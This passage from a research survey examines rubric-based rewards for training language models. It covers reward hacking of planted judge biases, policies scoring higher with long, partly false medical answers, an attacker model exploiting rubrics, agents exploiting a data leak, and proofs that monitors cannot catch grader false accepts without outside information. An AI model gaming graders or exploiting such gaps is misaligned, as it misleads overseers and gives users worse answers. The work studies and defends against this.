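where the clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge, and b is 1 if the answer has the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, a fixed format and praise for the answer itself. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on an instruction-following dataset or on HealthBench. Hacking began, by the researchers' definition, when the reward had pulled away from the clean score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

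| Planted preference | Instruction following | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Blessings | No hacking | Step 68 |
| Fixed format | Step 301 | No hacking |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The policy found a bias sooner if the feature already tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. On instruction following, the ratio was 1.09 for the particular words and 0.53 for self-praise. When training reinforces good answers, the features that accompany them become more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often. The trigger phrases in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs behaved similarly. Six runs is a small sample, but the order was the same when Wang and colleagues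 changed the size of the bonus.

Once the policy has found a feature, how fast hacking spreads depends on how easily the policy can produce it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the words, blessings and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the fixed format only 66% of the time. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly.

Self-praise took the longest to appear, so an expert who looked at outputs from step 400 would probably have found nothing wrong. It also did the most damage. Training with the clean judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1.

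Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training outputs and scores, but not the clean scores, and compares early answers with late ones to find where hacking starts. It detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting point was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

These biases are cruder than natural ones. A bonus of 0.5 is large when the researchers count any clean score above 0.5 as a success, and a real judge's bias toward self-praise would raise scores less reliably. Still, the experiment shows that a model can train for hundreds of steps without exploiting a judge's bias, and may never exploit some biases during a run.

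### High scores for worse answers

A policy can also exploit a rubric when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. A short answer says no, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and suggests paracetamol after checking with a pharmacist. A long answer covers the same points and several others, but adds the false and dangerous claim that the two drugs are safe together if the patient takes them six hours apart.

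| Criterion | Weight | Short, correct answer | Long, partly false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Names a safer painkiller | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Explains how the drugs interact | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Lists three warning signs of bleeding | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| Mentions regular blood tests | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
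| **Reward** | 3.7 | 2.0/3.7 = **0.54** | 3.7/3.7 = **1.00** |

Adding a criterion for accuracy narrows the gap but may not reverse the order. With a weight of 0.9, which Gunjal and colleagues used for pitfalls, the short answer rises to 2.9/4.6, or 0.63, and the long one falls to 3.7/4.6, or 0.80, so the long answer still wins. The short answer wins only if the judge notices the false sentence and the accuracy criterion has a weight above 1.7, the combined weight of the three criteria that only the long answer meets.

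Narrowing the score gap between long and short answers doesn't help either, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The long answers in a mixed group get the same advantage whether they score 0.46 or 0.17 higher than the short ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues found this pattern in their medical run with the strong judge. They had the three panel models compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

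| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in all four runs. The strong judge reduced the fall in overall quality by roughly half in medicine and about four fifths in science, so better judging helped but didn't remove the problem.

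However, the judges without a rubric were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medicine, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers. Each configuration also had only one training run.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal with a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, and three runs per method. Here the yardstick was a set of criteria that physicians had written for HealthBench and that training never used. The policy's score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' held-out criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which asks that a referral to a doctor not be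 buried in text. (A language model applied all these criteria, so physicians wrote the standard but didn't grade the answers.)

The researchers also found the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A developer could run this test on any rubric, and it requires only some judging.

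Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to missing criteria, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for a missed diagnosis with easy points. When the researchers grouped the same criteria without rewording them, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9. Making the answers 42% shorter barely changed that score.

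The sum therefore explains only part of the drop. In another variant, the researchers put every criterion into a single group, so there was nothing to add up, and the policy still scored only 36.9, far below the untrained model's 54.1. Missing criteria are a likely reason for the rest of the drop.

The damage also varies by subject. The paper used criteria held out from training to measure a quality it calls appropriateness. The policy's score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing. Judges without a rubric can't reliably settle whether the policy got worse either. In science, one preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and another in 90.3%.

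### Why rules written in advance leave gaps

Language models, not experts, wrote the rubrics behind the Scale AI result. The rubrics come from a dataset described in *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and built by a fully automated pipeline. Models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview are given a question and a reference answer and propose criteria, which a model then merges. That model also examines two high-scoring answers and adds criteria for what makes them exceptional. Medical questions have more than 30 criteria on average.

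Criteria written by looking at good answers list what those answers contain. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 of the criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to those rewarding the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style. Only 8.6% went to those rewarding the absence of errors or other faults. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The rise was largest for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall.

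The imbalance is partly due to judge errors. Li and colleagues tried adding criteria that penalise faults, but the judge applied them so inaccurately that the trained model's HealthBench score dropped from 66.2 to 63.2. They went back to using only positive weights, so the rubric no longer penalised bad content.

Even a careful author has trouble listing faults in advance. An answer about warfarin needs only a few well-known facts, but it can mislead in many ways, and the author will mostly think of those that have come up before. An author who has only seen ordinary replies to a worried parent would not think to forbid a 10,900-character reply.

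Training then reinforces any answer that happens to score well through a gap the rubric's author missed, even if the policy never sees the rubric. A gap that affects one ordinary answer in a thousand would hardly show up in a test of the rubric, but training gives the policy many chances to come across it. The medical runs at Scale AI each sampled about a million answers, with 16 per prompt over five passes through the data.

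In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an attacker could find such gaps. Their benchmark has 169 tasks that demand a confident conclusion from documents that don't support one, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. Each task has a certificate, a hidden list of claims the documents do and don't allow. One language model writes a rubric from the question and documents alone. A second, Claude Opus 5, acts as the attacker, reading the rubric and writing an answer designed to score well. A third uses the rubric to score that answer and a prepared honest one. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and a final check finds that it violates the certificate.

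One task was to state, without hedging, the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials of prevention and gave no such probability. Claude Sonnet's rubric still gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant no chance of an effect. It also reserved 30 of its 100 points for a single percentage stated without uncertainty. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

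Across 150 tasks, the rate at which the attacker exploited rubrics ranged from 8% for those written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate for three of the rubric writers, for example from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, but all three still wrote many exploitable rubrics. The attacker never exploited rubrics based on the certificates in the 45 difficult tasks. This was almost inevitable because the same certificates defined what counted as a violation, but it confirms that someone who knows the trap can write a rubric that avoids it.

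The exact percentages are not very reliable. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the model that checked for violations, the exploitation rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6. They also did not train a policy. Their attacker is given the rubric and makes a single attempt to exploit it, whereas a policy in training receives only scores but gets many attempts.

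The same kind of attack could help developers repair rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses adversarial testing to fix defects before training. A rubric that survives one attacker may still have gaps that a policy finds later.

### Rules written by experts

Language models wrote the rubrics in most of these studies, but an expert's rubric is also a proxy, and a policy can meet its criteria without giving a good answer. HealthBench's rubrics, which physicians wrote, put more weight on presence than on absence, as the automated ones do (76.1% versus 22.5%, by Mahmoud and colleagues' count).

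Written scoring rules also reward length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives HealthBench scores with and without a correction that, on the benchmark's hard questions, deducts about 7.8 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. The medical model it describes averaged about 4,100 characters on those questions. Without the correction, it ranked above GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. With it, the model scored 25.3, below GPT-5.6 (41.2) and Claude Opus 5 (32.0). Longer answers may contain more that is useful to a patient, so the correction may also penalize useful content. Still, some of the reported gains on this benchmark may come from length. Li and colleagues reported that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on their rubrics beat GPT-5 on HealthBench, 69.3 to 67.2, before this correction existed.

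The physicians' rubrics seem to leave smaller gaps. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison on HealthBench questions, in 33% of decided cases judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy while judges without it preferred the untrained model, compared with 70% under the automated rubrics. Overall quality also fell less, from 4.64 to 4.41. But the policy had trained on the automated rubrics and was scored on the physicians' criteria only in the test, so training had never rewarded it for finding their gaps. If it had trained on the criterion about buried referrals, it might have learned to put the referral in the first line and keep the same 10,000 characters below it.

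An expert who reads that answer can reject it for a fault that no criterion mentions, but experts who only write rules before training never see the answer.

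## What do expert judgements add that the grader's own record cannot supply?

Expert judgements can help find a grader's false accepts. The record of a training run contains every prompt, output, score and version of the policy, but in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin prove that no method of analysing this record, such as looking for sudden jumps in the scores, can find the false accepts reliably. The record lacks the necessary information, so more data from the same grader or better statistics wouldn't help.

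### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a model answers tax questions, and the grader checks only that each answer cites the right section of the tax code. When asked whether an expense is deductible, the model sometimes says yes and sometimes says no, but it always cites the right section. The grader accepts both answers, and would do so whether or not the expense is deductible.

If the same training run starts in both worlds with the same random choices, the policy gets the same first prompt and writes the same output. The grader checks only the citation, so it gives the same score, and the policy's weights change in the same way. The second step therefore starts from the same policy, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. After thousands of steps the two records are identical, even though the answers that are right in one world are wrong in the other.

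Moya and colleagues derive three limits from this argument. They assume that the grader stays fixed during training and never rejects a correct output, so the worlds differ only in which accepted outputs are correct.

To detect false accepts, a monitor must distinguish runs where every accepted output is right from runs where some are wrong. An alarm that depends only on the grader's record goes off equally often in both when the records match. If it catches 90% of runs with false accepts, it also raises a false alarm on 90% of the matching runs without them.

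A monitor that knows false accepts exist still can't tell from the grader's record which outputs they are. Suppose the grader has accepted some correct outputs and some incorrect ones, and imagine a second world where the correct ones are incorrect and vice versa. Both worlds contain false accepts and produce the same record, so any verdict the monitor gives on an accepted output is true in one world and false in the other. Its error probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1, so in at least one of them it does no better than a coin flip.

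The swap also rules out the lesser goal of adjusting the training so that false accepts become rarer but right answers don't. An adjustment based only on the record has the same effect in both worlds, but the outputs it should suppress in one are those it should protect in the other.

The penalty that keeps the policy near its reference copy limits how far the policy moves, but does not control whether it moves towards right answers or false accepts. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference copy is K, the policy's probability of a false accept can differ from the reference copy's by at most √(K/2), which is ten percentage points when K is 0.02.

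### Rising acceptance, falling accuracy

Let p be the share of outputs the grader accepts, and q the share of those that are wrong. The policy is then right on p(1 − q) of its outputs. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the average score rises by 60%, but accuracy falls from 35% to 32%.

To see when q grows, consider a policy with only three possible outputs: a right one with probability g, a wrong one that the grader accepts with probability h, and one that the grader rejects. Under idealised training, with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise,

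rate of change of log(h/g) = (1 − p)(h − g)

Whichever accepted output is already more common therefore gains on the other. In a real model, the same weights produce all outputs, and the expression becomes

rate of change of log(h/g) = p(1 − p) [(H − G)·(G − N) + q|H − G|²]

where G, H and N are the directions in which the weights would have to move to make right, wrongly accepted and rejected outputs more likely. The first term is positive if the changes that favour right outputs over rejected ones also favour false accepts over right outputs. It can also be negative, and then it holds false accepts back. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so false accepts become easier to reinforce as they become more common.

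Moya and colleagues ran a small simulation that started with 30% of accepted outputs wrong, and accuracy first rose and then fell. When they scored the same run as if every accepted output had been right, accuracy rose throughout. We cannot tell from the grader's record which result is correct.

The limits hold for a monitor that must work under every truth consistent with the grader's scores. Some of those truths are absurd, such as a world where "Thought Process:" correctly answers a mathematics question. Anyone who reads that output can rule that world out, but only by using knowledge from outside the record. An expert can supply such knowledge, and so might a reference answer, an extra test or a second language model. The proof shows that a monitor needs outside information to be reliable, but not that the information has to come from experts. (Allowing false rejects wouldn't weaken the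 limits, since it only adds more possible worlds.)

### Using audits to correct training

An audit rules out every world that disagrees with the auditor's verdict. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the training update itself. Let A be the change in the weights that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and F the change that raises the probability of a false accept fastest, estimated from accepted outputs that auditors have marked wrong. The corrected update is

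A − λ (F − (F·A / |A|²) A)

λ sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting F makes false accepts rarer, but it could also make right answers rarer, because the two may share features. The term in brackets is therefore F minus its part along A. This keeps the correction from changing how fast acceptance is growing at that moment, so any probability it removes from false accepts goes to right answers. In one simulation, a correction without this step at first reduced both false accepts and right answers.

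If the audits cover every false accept that the policy produces, the method guarantees that false accepts become rarer whenever the correction outweighs the pull of the rewards. If, in addition, that pull never exceeds D and the audits keep supplying a useful direction of strength at least κ, the share of false accepts stays below a bound that converges exponentially from its starting value to D/(4λκ).

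With partial audits, the developer has to estimate F. If auditors check a random quarter of accepted outputs, each false accept they find counts four times. This estimate is right on average, but a single update can point the wrong way, especially if audits are rare. Auditors' mistakes also weaken the correction.

The researchers tested this by training Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. An output was correct only if every digit was correct, but the grader checked just the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the correct last two digits, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Accuracy was 97.2% when the correction used audits of all accepted outputs, and 95.2% when it used audits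 of a quarter of them.

This is a toy task with a tiny model and a single planted shortcut. The researchers had already taught the model the shortcut by including it in 30% of its fine-tuning examples. The task's rules determine whether an output is right, so the audits didn't depend on anyone's judgement. Human experts couldn't audit a quarter of accepted outputs in a large run. If a grader accepted half of the five million outputs in DeepSeek-R1's run, experts would have to check more than 600,000.

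### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues found a useful warning signal that doesn't require any outside judge during training. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then measured how probable those answers were under the same policy with and without the rubric in its instructions:

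gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

If the averages are −1.4 without the rubric and −1.0 with it, the gap is −0.4. The gap is normally negative because the policy was given the rubric when it generated the answers. It approaches zero as the policy learns to generate such answers without the rubric.

In each of the four medical and science runs, the gap closely followed the scores from the panel of three frontier models, with a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Answers lengthened most in the runs with the weak judge, where the gap stalled, so growing answer length doesn't explain the pattern.

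However, stopping training at the right moment would have gained little. In medical runs with policies of three sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, while stopping at the weak judge's own peak, near the end of training, gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below.

The gap comes from the policy's own probabilities, but this does not contradict the detection limit, which concerns monitors that must work whatever the truth is. If the panel's verdicts were reversed on every criterion that the training judge passed, the policy, the rubric and the training scores would not change. The gap would therefore follow exactly the same curve, but it would no longer track the panel's scores.

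The gap worked because answers written with the rubric in the instructions were good by the panel's standard. With the rubric, even the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science, higher than the policies trained with the weak judge ever scored without it. The researchers needed the panel to establish this, so a developer would need some outside judgement to check that it also holds in a new field before relying on the gap there.

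The gap also can't show what a rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, yet judges without the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model's answers.

### What expert answers and rubrics add

The information argument does not establish whether the outside knowledge must come from an expert. Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources of this knowledge by training on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others.

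| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's 1-to-10 rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's 1-to-10 rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Reference answers added 7.8 points to plain ratings and 3.9 points to model-written rubrics. Human-written rubrics did no better than rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers, even though the test used physicians' rubrics, which should have favoured the human-written ones.

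Gunjal and colleagues call expert guidance crucial, but these results don't support so strong a claim. In a related comparison without reference answers, rubrics written by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, nearly as high as the score from human-written rubrics. Rubrics written by other models led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%, so the choice of rubric writer mattered almost as much as having a reference answer. The paper gives no error bars for these figures, and differences of a point or two may be chance.

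Expert answers aren't always a high standard either. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubricon* that HealthBench's human-written answers don't score highly on the benchmark's own expert rubrics. That may be why imitating expert answers did worst in the table.

None of this tests expert judgements of real outputs, since the experts in the comparison supplied answers and rubrics. Such judgements might help because an expert marking the policy's outputs can see errors that a model writing rubrics may not anticipate. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models' trouble anticipating these errors explains why the score stayed at 37.2% when they removed the pitfall criteria from model-written rubrics.

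For questions with short answers, a reference answer may be all the expert input a grader needs. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) converted 638,000 multiple-choice questions from Chinese university exams, with expert-written answers, into open questions. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o then judged whether responses matched the expert's answer. The two models agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.87 on these questions and above 0.85 on school mathematics. Both also agreed strongly with human annotators on 500 responses.

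Su and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter grader on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B. In their best configuration, a policy trained with this grader answered 31.2% of the test questions correctly, compared with 24.2% for a policy trained with exact matching. As the policy's training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the trained grader but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with exact matching.

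Some judges are unusable even with a reference answer. In one configuration, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge had the same expert answers but gave correct responses such low probabilities that training lowered the policy's score from 15.0% to 10.9%. The reference answers also don't have to come from experts. On two other datasets, with answers from web users and from language models, the trained grader beat exact matching by 8 to 16 points.

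The exam answers were only about four words long, and the mathematics answers were 30 to 50. A compliance memo has no single correct answer like these, because many different memos could be adequate. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B usually accepted a response that contained only "Thought process:". Su and colleagues also used this judge to mark their test, so a policy that had learned to exploit it could have scored well on the test too.

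### Improving rubrics without expert labels

Two recent methods improve model-written rubrics without asking experts to label anything. Both have language models test draft rubrics on actual answers.

Tkachenko and colleagues start with five draft rubrics for a task, five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one. For each criterion, they compute

edge = pass rate of the strong model's answers − pass rate of the weak model's answers

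If 80% of the strong answers and 30% of the weak ones pass a criterion, its edge is 0.5. The method keeps the draft with the highest average edge and adds criteria it lacks, some of them from the other drafts or the task's instructions. To find more, a language model deliberately writes poor answers whose faults the rubric might miss, and another model looks for those faults. A model also writes an answer that meets every criterion, and a reviewer looks for what is still missing. Finally, the method removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and any that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy. The researchers ran the adding and removing steps twice.

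Instead of expert labels, the edge uses outside information that is easier to get, namely that one model is generally better than the other. It can mislead when the weaker model writes the better answer.

Tkachenko and colleagues evaluated the new rubrics by using them to rank answers from eight models and comparing the results with rankings from expert-written rubrics. The average rank correlation was 0.428, up from 0.359 for the first drafts. The best competing method reached 0.393. Much of the improvement in the first round came from writing poor answers and looking for their faults, which raised the correlation from 0.362 to 0.388.

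The method's rubrics also worked better as training rewards. A Qwen3.5-9B policy trained with them scored 4.5% higher on held-out HealthBench prompts than one trained with the competing method's rubrics. The study didn't train a policy with the physicians' rubrics, so it doesn't show whether the generated rubrics are worse for training than the physicians' or by how much.

On two of the four benchmarks in the ranking test, the rubric writer also received expert reasoning or human-written answers. It received neither on the other two and still produced the rubrics that agreed best with the experts'. But the margins were small compared with the statistical uncertainty, and a correlation of 0.428 leaves a lot of disagreement.

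Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the attack-and-repair approach in *Rubric Armor*. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, if the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, the answer might do so but place the city in Asia. Once a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria remain. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row bring no improvement.

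In tests on pairs of answers where the better one was known, the rubrics picked it 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. They also gave the best training results in 13 of 15 settings.

The full method, which involves both writing answers and trying to exploit the rubric, raised accuracy from 70.1% to 77.1%. Looking for weaknesses without writing answers raised it to only 71.7%, and writing answers without trying to exploit the rubric raised it to only 72.8%.

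The case for collecting labels first rests on two claims: that rubrics should be tested on real answers, and that experts have to read those answers. Both studies support the first claim but are evidence against the second, at least for faults that a language model can recognise. A fault that no model in the system recognises stays in the rubric, and such faults are probably more common in specialist work. Tkachenko and colleagues still recommend that experts always review generated rubrics.

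Several of these researchers work for companies that sell expert data. Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues did their research at Scale AI, and Tkachenko and colleagues work at Handshake AI. Their employers benefit from the advice to keep experts involved, but less from the findings that model-written rubrics can match human-written ones or improve without expert labels.

None of these papers appears to compare starting from labels with starting from rules when both use the same amount of expert time. Gunjal and colleagues come closest, but they don't report how much expert time the human-written rubrics or reference answers took, and none of their graders learned from expert verdicts on outputs. A fair test would give two teams the same number of expert hours. One team would use them to mark outputs and fit a grader to the marks. The other would use them to write rubrics or correct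 generated ones, after automated attack and repair had removed the faults that can be fixed without an expert. Each grader would then be used to train a copy of the same policy, and other experts would judge the resulting outputs without knowing which grader was used.

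## How is a set of expert-labelled examples built, and how far can it be trusted?

A team that uses its experts' time to mark outputs gets a calibration set, the labelled outputs used to fit and test the grader. A wrong label can make a correct grader look faulty, or hide a fault if the grader makes the same mistake as the expert.

### Choosing what to label

The set starts with the policy's own outputs, since the grader will have to score outputs like them from the first step of training. Because training changes what the policy writes, the experts also need to see outputs from stronger models, which show what the policy may produce later, including mistakes that are harder to spot.

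*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a second attempt can reveal. A user asks a model to add a column of totals to a sales spreadsheet. One attempt writes formulas, and another pastes in fixed numbers that won't update when someone edits a sale. A rubric that checks only the totals gives both full marks, and its author may not notice that it fails to check for formulas without seeing the two attempts side by side.

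Researchers at Microsoft had language models repair draft rubrics for 259 spreadsheet tasks. In one version, the models saw a single solver's attempt, and in the other they saw attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The single-solver version changed 30 rubrics and the three-solver version changed 29, but only nine rubrics were changed in both. Among the rubrics repaired using three solvers' attempts, the share of the benchmark's required fixes that the rubric covered rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. Repairs based on one attempt brought no such gain. No experts took part, but an expert who reads several models' attempts should have the same advantage.

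Ordinary attempts contain few of the tricks that a policy learns in training, such as answering with only "Thought process:", which fooled Zhao and colleagues' judge. The developer therefore adds attempts to fool the grader, such as a fluent answer with one dangerous error. A language model that has read the draft rubric can write many of these, as the attacker did in *ImpossibleRubrics*. Experts need to label them too, because some turn out to be good answers.

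The set also needs plenty of both good and bad outputs. The false-accept rate is the share of bad outputs that the grader passes, so if bad outputs are scarce, even a low rate of labelling mistakes among the good ones can greatly inflate it. Suppose 100 of 2,000 outputs are bad, the grader is perfect, and an expert mislabels 5% of each kind. The expert fails 95 of the 100 bad outputs and 95 of the 1,900 good ones. The grader correctly passes those 95 good outputs, so it appears to wrongly accept half of the 190 outputs the expert failed. With 1,000 outputs of each kind and the same expert, its apparent false-accept rate is 5%.

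Nobody knows which outputs are bad until experts read them, so a developer may use a draft grader to pick out likely bad ones. For example, the draft grader might fail 100 of 1,000 outputs and pass the other 900. The experts would then label all 100 failed outputs and a random tenth of the passed ones.

| Draft grader's verdict | Outputs | Labelled | Bad among those labelled | Estimated bad in total |
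|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Pass | 900 | 90 | 9 | 90 |

The draft grader passed 9 of the 99 bad outputs in the labelled set, or 9%. But each labelled output in the second row represents ten outputs, so the real false-accept rate is about 90 in 180, or 50%. A developer who balances the set this way has to record how each output was chosen and weight it accordingly. The developer also has to count the deliberate tricks separately, because how often a grader accepts them depends on which tricks someone chose to write.

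### Labelling each output twice

Two experts then label each output separately, without knowing which model wrote it or how the grader scored it. If each expert is wrong on 10% of outputs and their mistakes are unrelated, then out of 1,000 outputs they agree on the right label for 810, agree on the wrong one for 10, and split on 180. A third expert with the same error rate decides the splits and gets 18 of them wrong. That leaves 28 wrong labels, compared with 100 from a single expert.

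The gain disappears if the experts make the same mistakes. Two people with the same misconception won't disagree about it, and an expert who hears a colleague's opinion first may adopt it. The experts should therefore discuss an output only after both have labelled it.

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), experts rated critiques of argued positions with the source hidden, although they could often tell when a language model had written one. When their ratings differed widely, they discussed why. An expert who had overlooked something, such as another reading of the position, could add a new rating and note the reason. The main rater also checked the cases where she disagreed most with the strongest language-model raters.

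Rating a short position and critique took 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes per rating, labelling 500 outputs twice each would take about 167 hours, not counting any discussion.

Each label should come with a reason, because a developer can't learn from "fail" alone what the grader should look for. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) tests whether a system can learn an expert's criteria from comments in the margins of a text. Refining a draft rubric against the comments improved its coverage of the reference criteria in five of six subject areas and reduced it in none. But the refined rubrics contained slightly more unsuitable criteria on average, and overall agreement with the reference rubric improved in only four areas. A language model made these comparisons, so the evidence is modest.

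Experts' reasons can also reveal errors when their labels agree. If one compliance officer fails a memo for a wrong date and another fails it for a missing disclosure, their labels match, but each may have missed the fault the other found.

Before fitting anything, the developer holds back part of the set, keeping all outputs to the same prompt on the same side of the split. Otherwise a trained grader could do well on the held-back part by memorising what the right answer to a particular prompt looked like. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted this kind of leak in a machine-learning task for AI agents by letting the same entities, such as users or devices, appear in both the training data and the public test data. Language-model judges found that agents exploited the leak in 82.5% of runs by looking up each entity's earlier values, which did not help with new entities.

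### Criteria drift

People often work out what they want by grading, although the procedure assumes that experts know their standard before they start. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine software practitioners use a tool for building automatic checks. In the supplied task, a model extracted the names of entities from 100 tweets. The practitioners marked outputs good or bad, and the tool selected the checks that best matched their marks. Marking led them to keep changing the criteria they were marking by, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

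Some participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by failing any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant hadn't considered whether "Nike" was an acceptable entity when the tweet said "#Nike", and had to decide after seeing outputs that treated it both ways. Even the two participants who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria kept revising them.

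A new criterion usually makes the standard more complete, but a relaxed criterion is harder to interpret. The expert may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or may have got used to a model that keeps breaking it. The labels change in the same way in both cases, so only the expert's written reasons can help to tell them apart.

A study of nine people working on a supplied task for about an hour can show that criteria drift happens, but not how much it matters for specialists judging work in their own field. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024; final version 2026) comes closer to answering that question. Experts in nutrition and in mathematics teaching, lay users and five language models wrote criteria from a prompt alone, and again after reading outputs.

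Criteria drifted here too, as experts added criteria in response to errors in the outputs and lay users added them in response to gaps, while the language models did neither. But the experts often wrote their factual criteria when they read the prompt, so much of their standard existed before they saw any output. This weakens the case for collecting labels before writing any rules. Writing criteria after seeing outputs also carries a risk, because all three groups then tended to write about features the outputs contained. Szymanski and colleagues warn that language models in particular may build an output's flaws into the criteria.

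Experts can also change their verdicts when their criteria stay the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. They weren't told that one idea, written by a person, appeared in both rounds. Its average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could easily be chance, but individual ratings changed much more. Test–retest reliability was 0.586, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their first rating exactly. A single person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the change could be distinguished from noise. The researchers hardly changed how much importance they gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities.

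Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted an automatic evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. Fitting made the evaluator match those ratings better, but the new ideas were no improvement once the analysis corrected for how much each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed. That correction relies on one noisy rating per person in each round, so the study can't rule out a small real gain. Research ideas are also unusually hard to rate, and checking a dose or a tax rule should give more consistent labels.

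The experts can label the first batch as practice, agree on a written standard, and label the batch again before starting on the rest. One practitioner in Shankar and colleagues' study thought everyone should look at 20 or more outputs before choosing criteria. The developer can then show the experts some outputs twice, weeks apart, to measure how consistent their labels are.

### Agreement beyond chance

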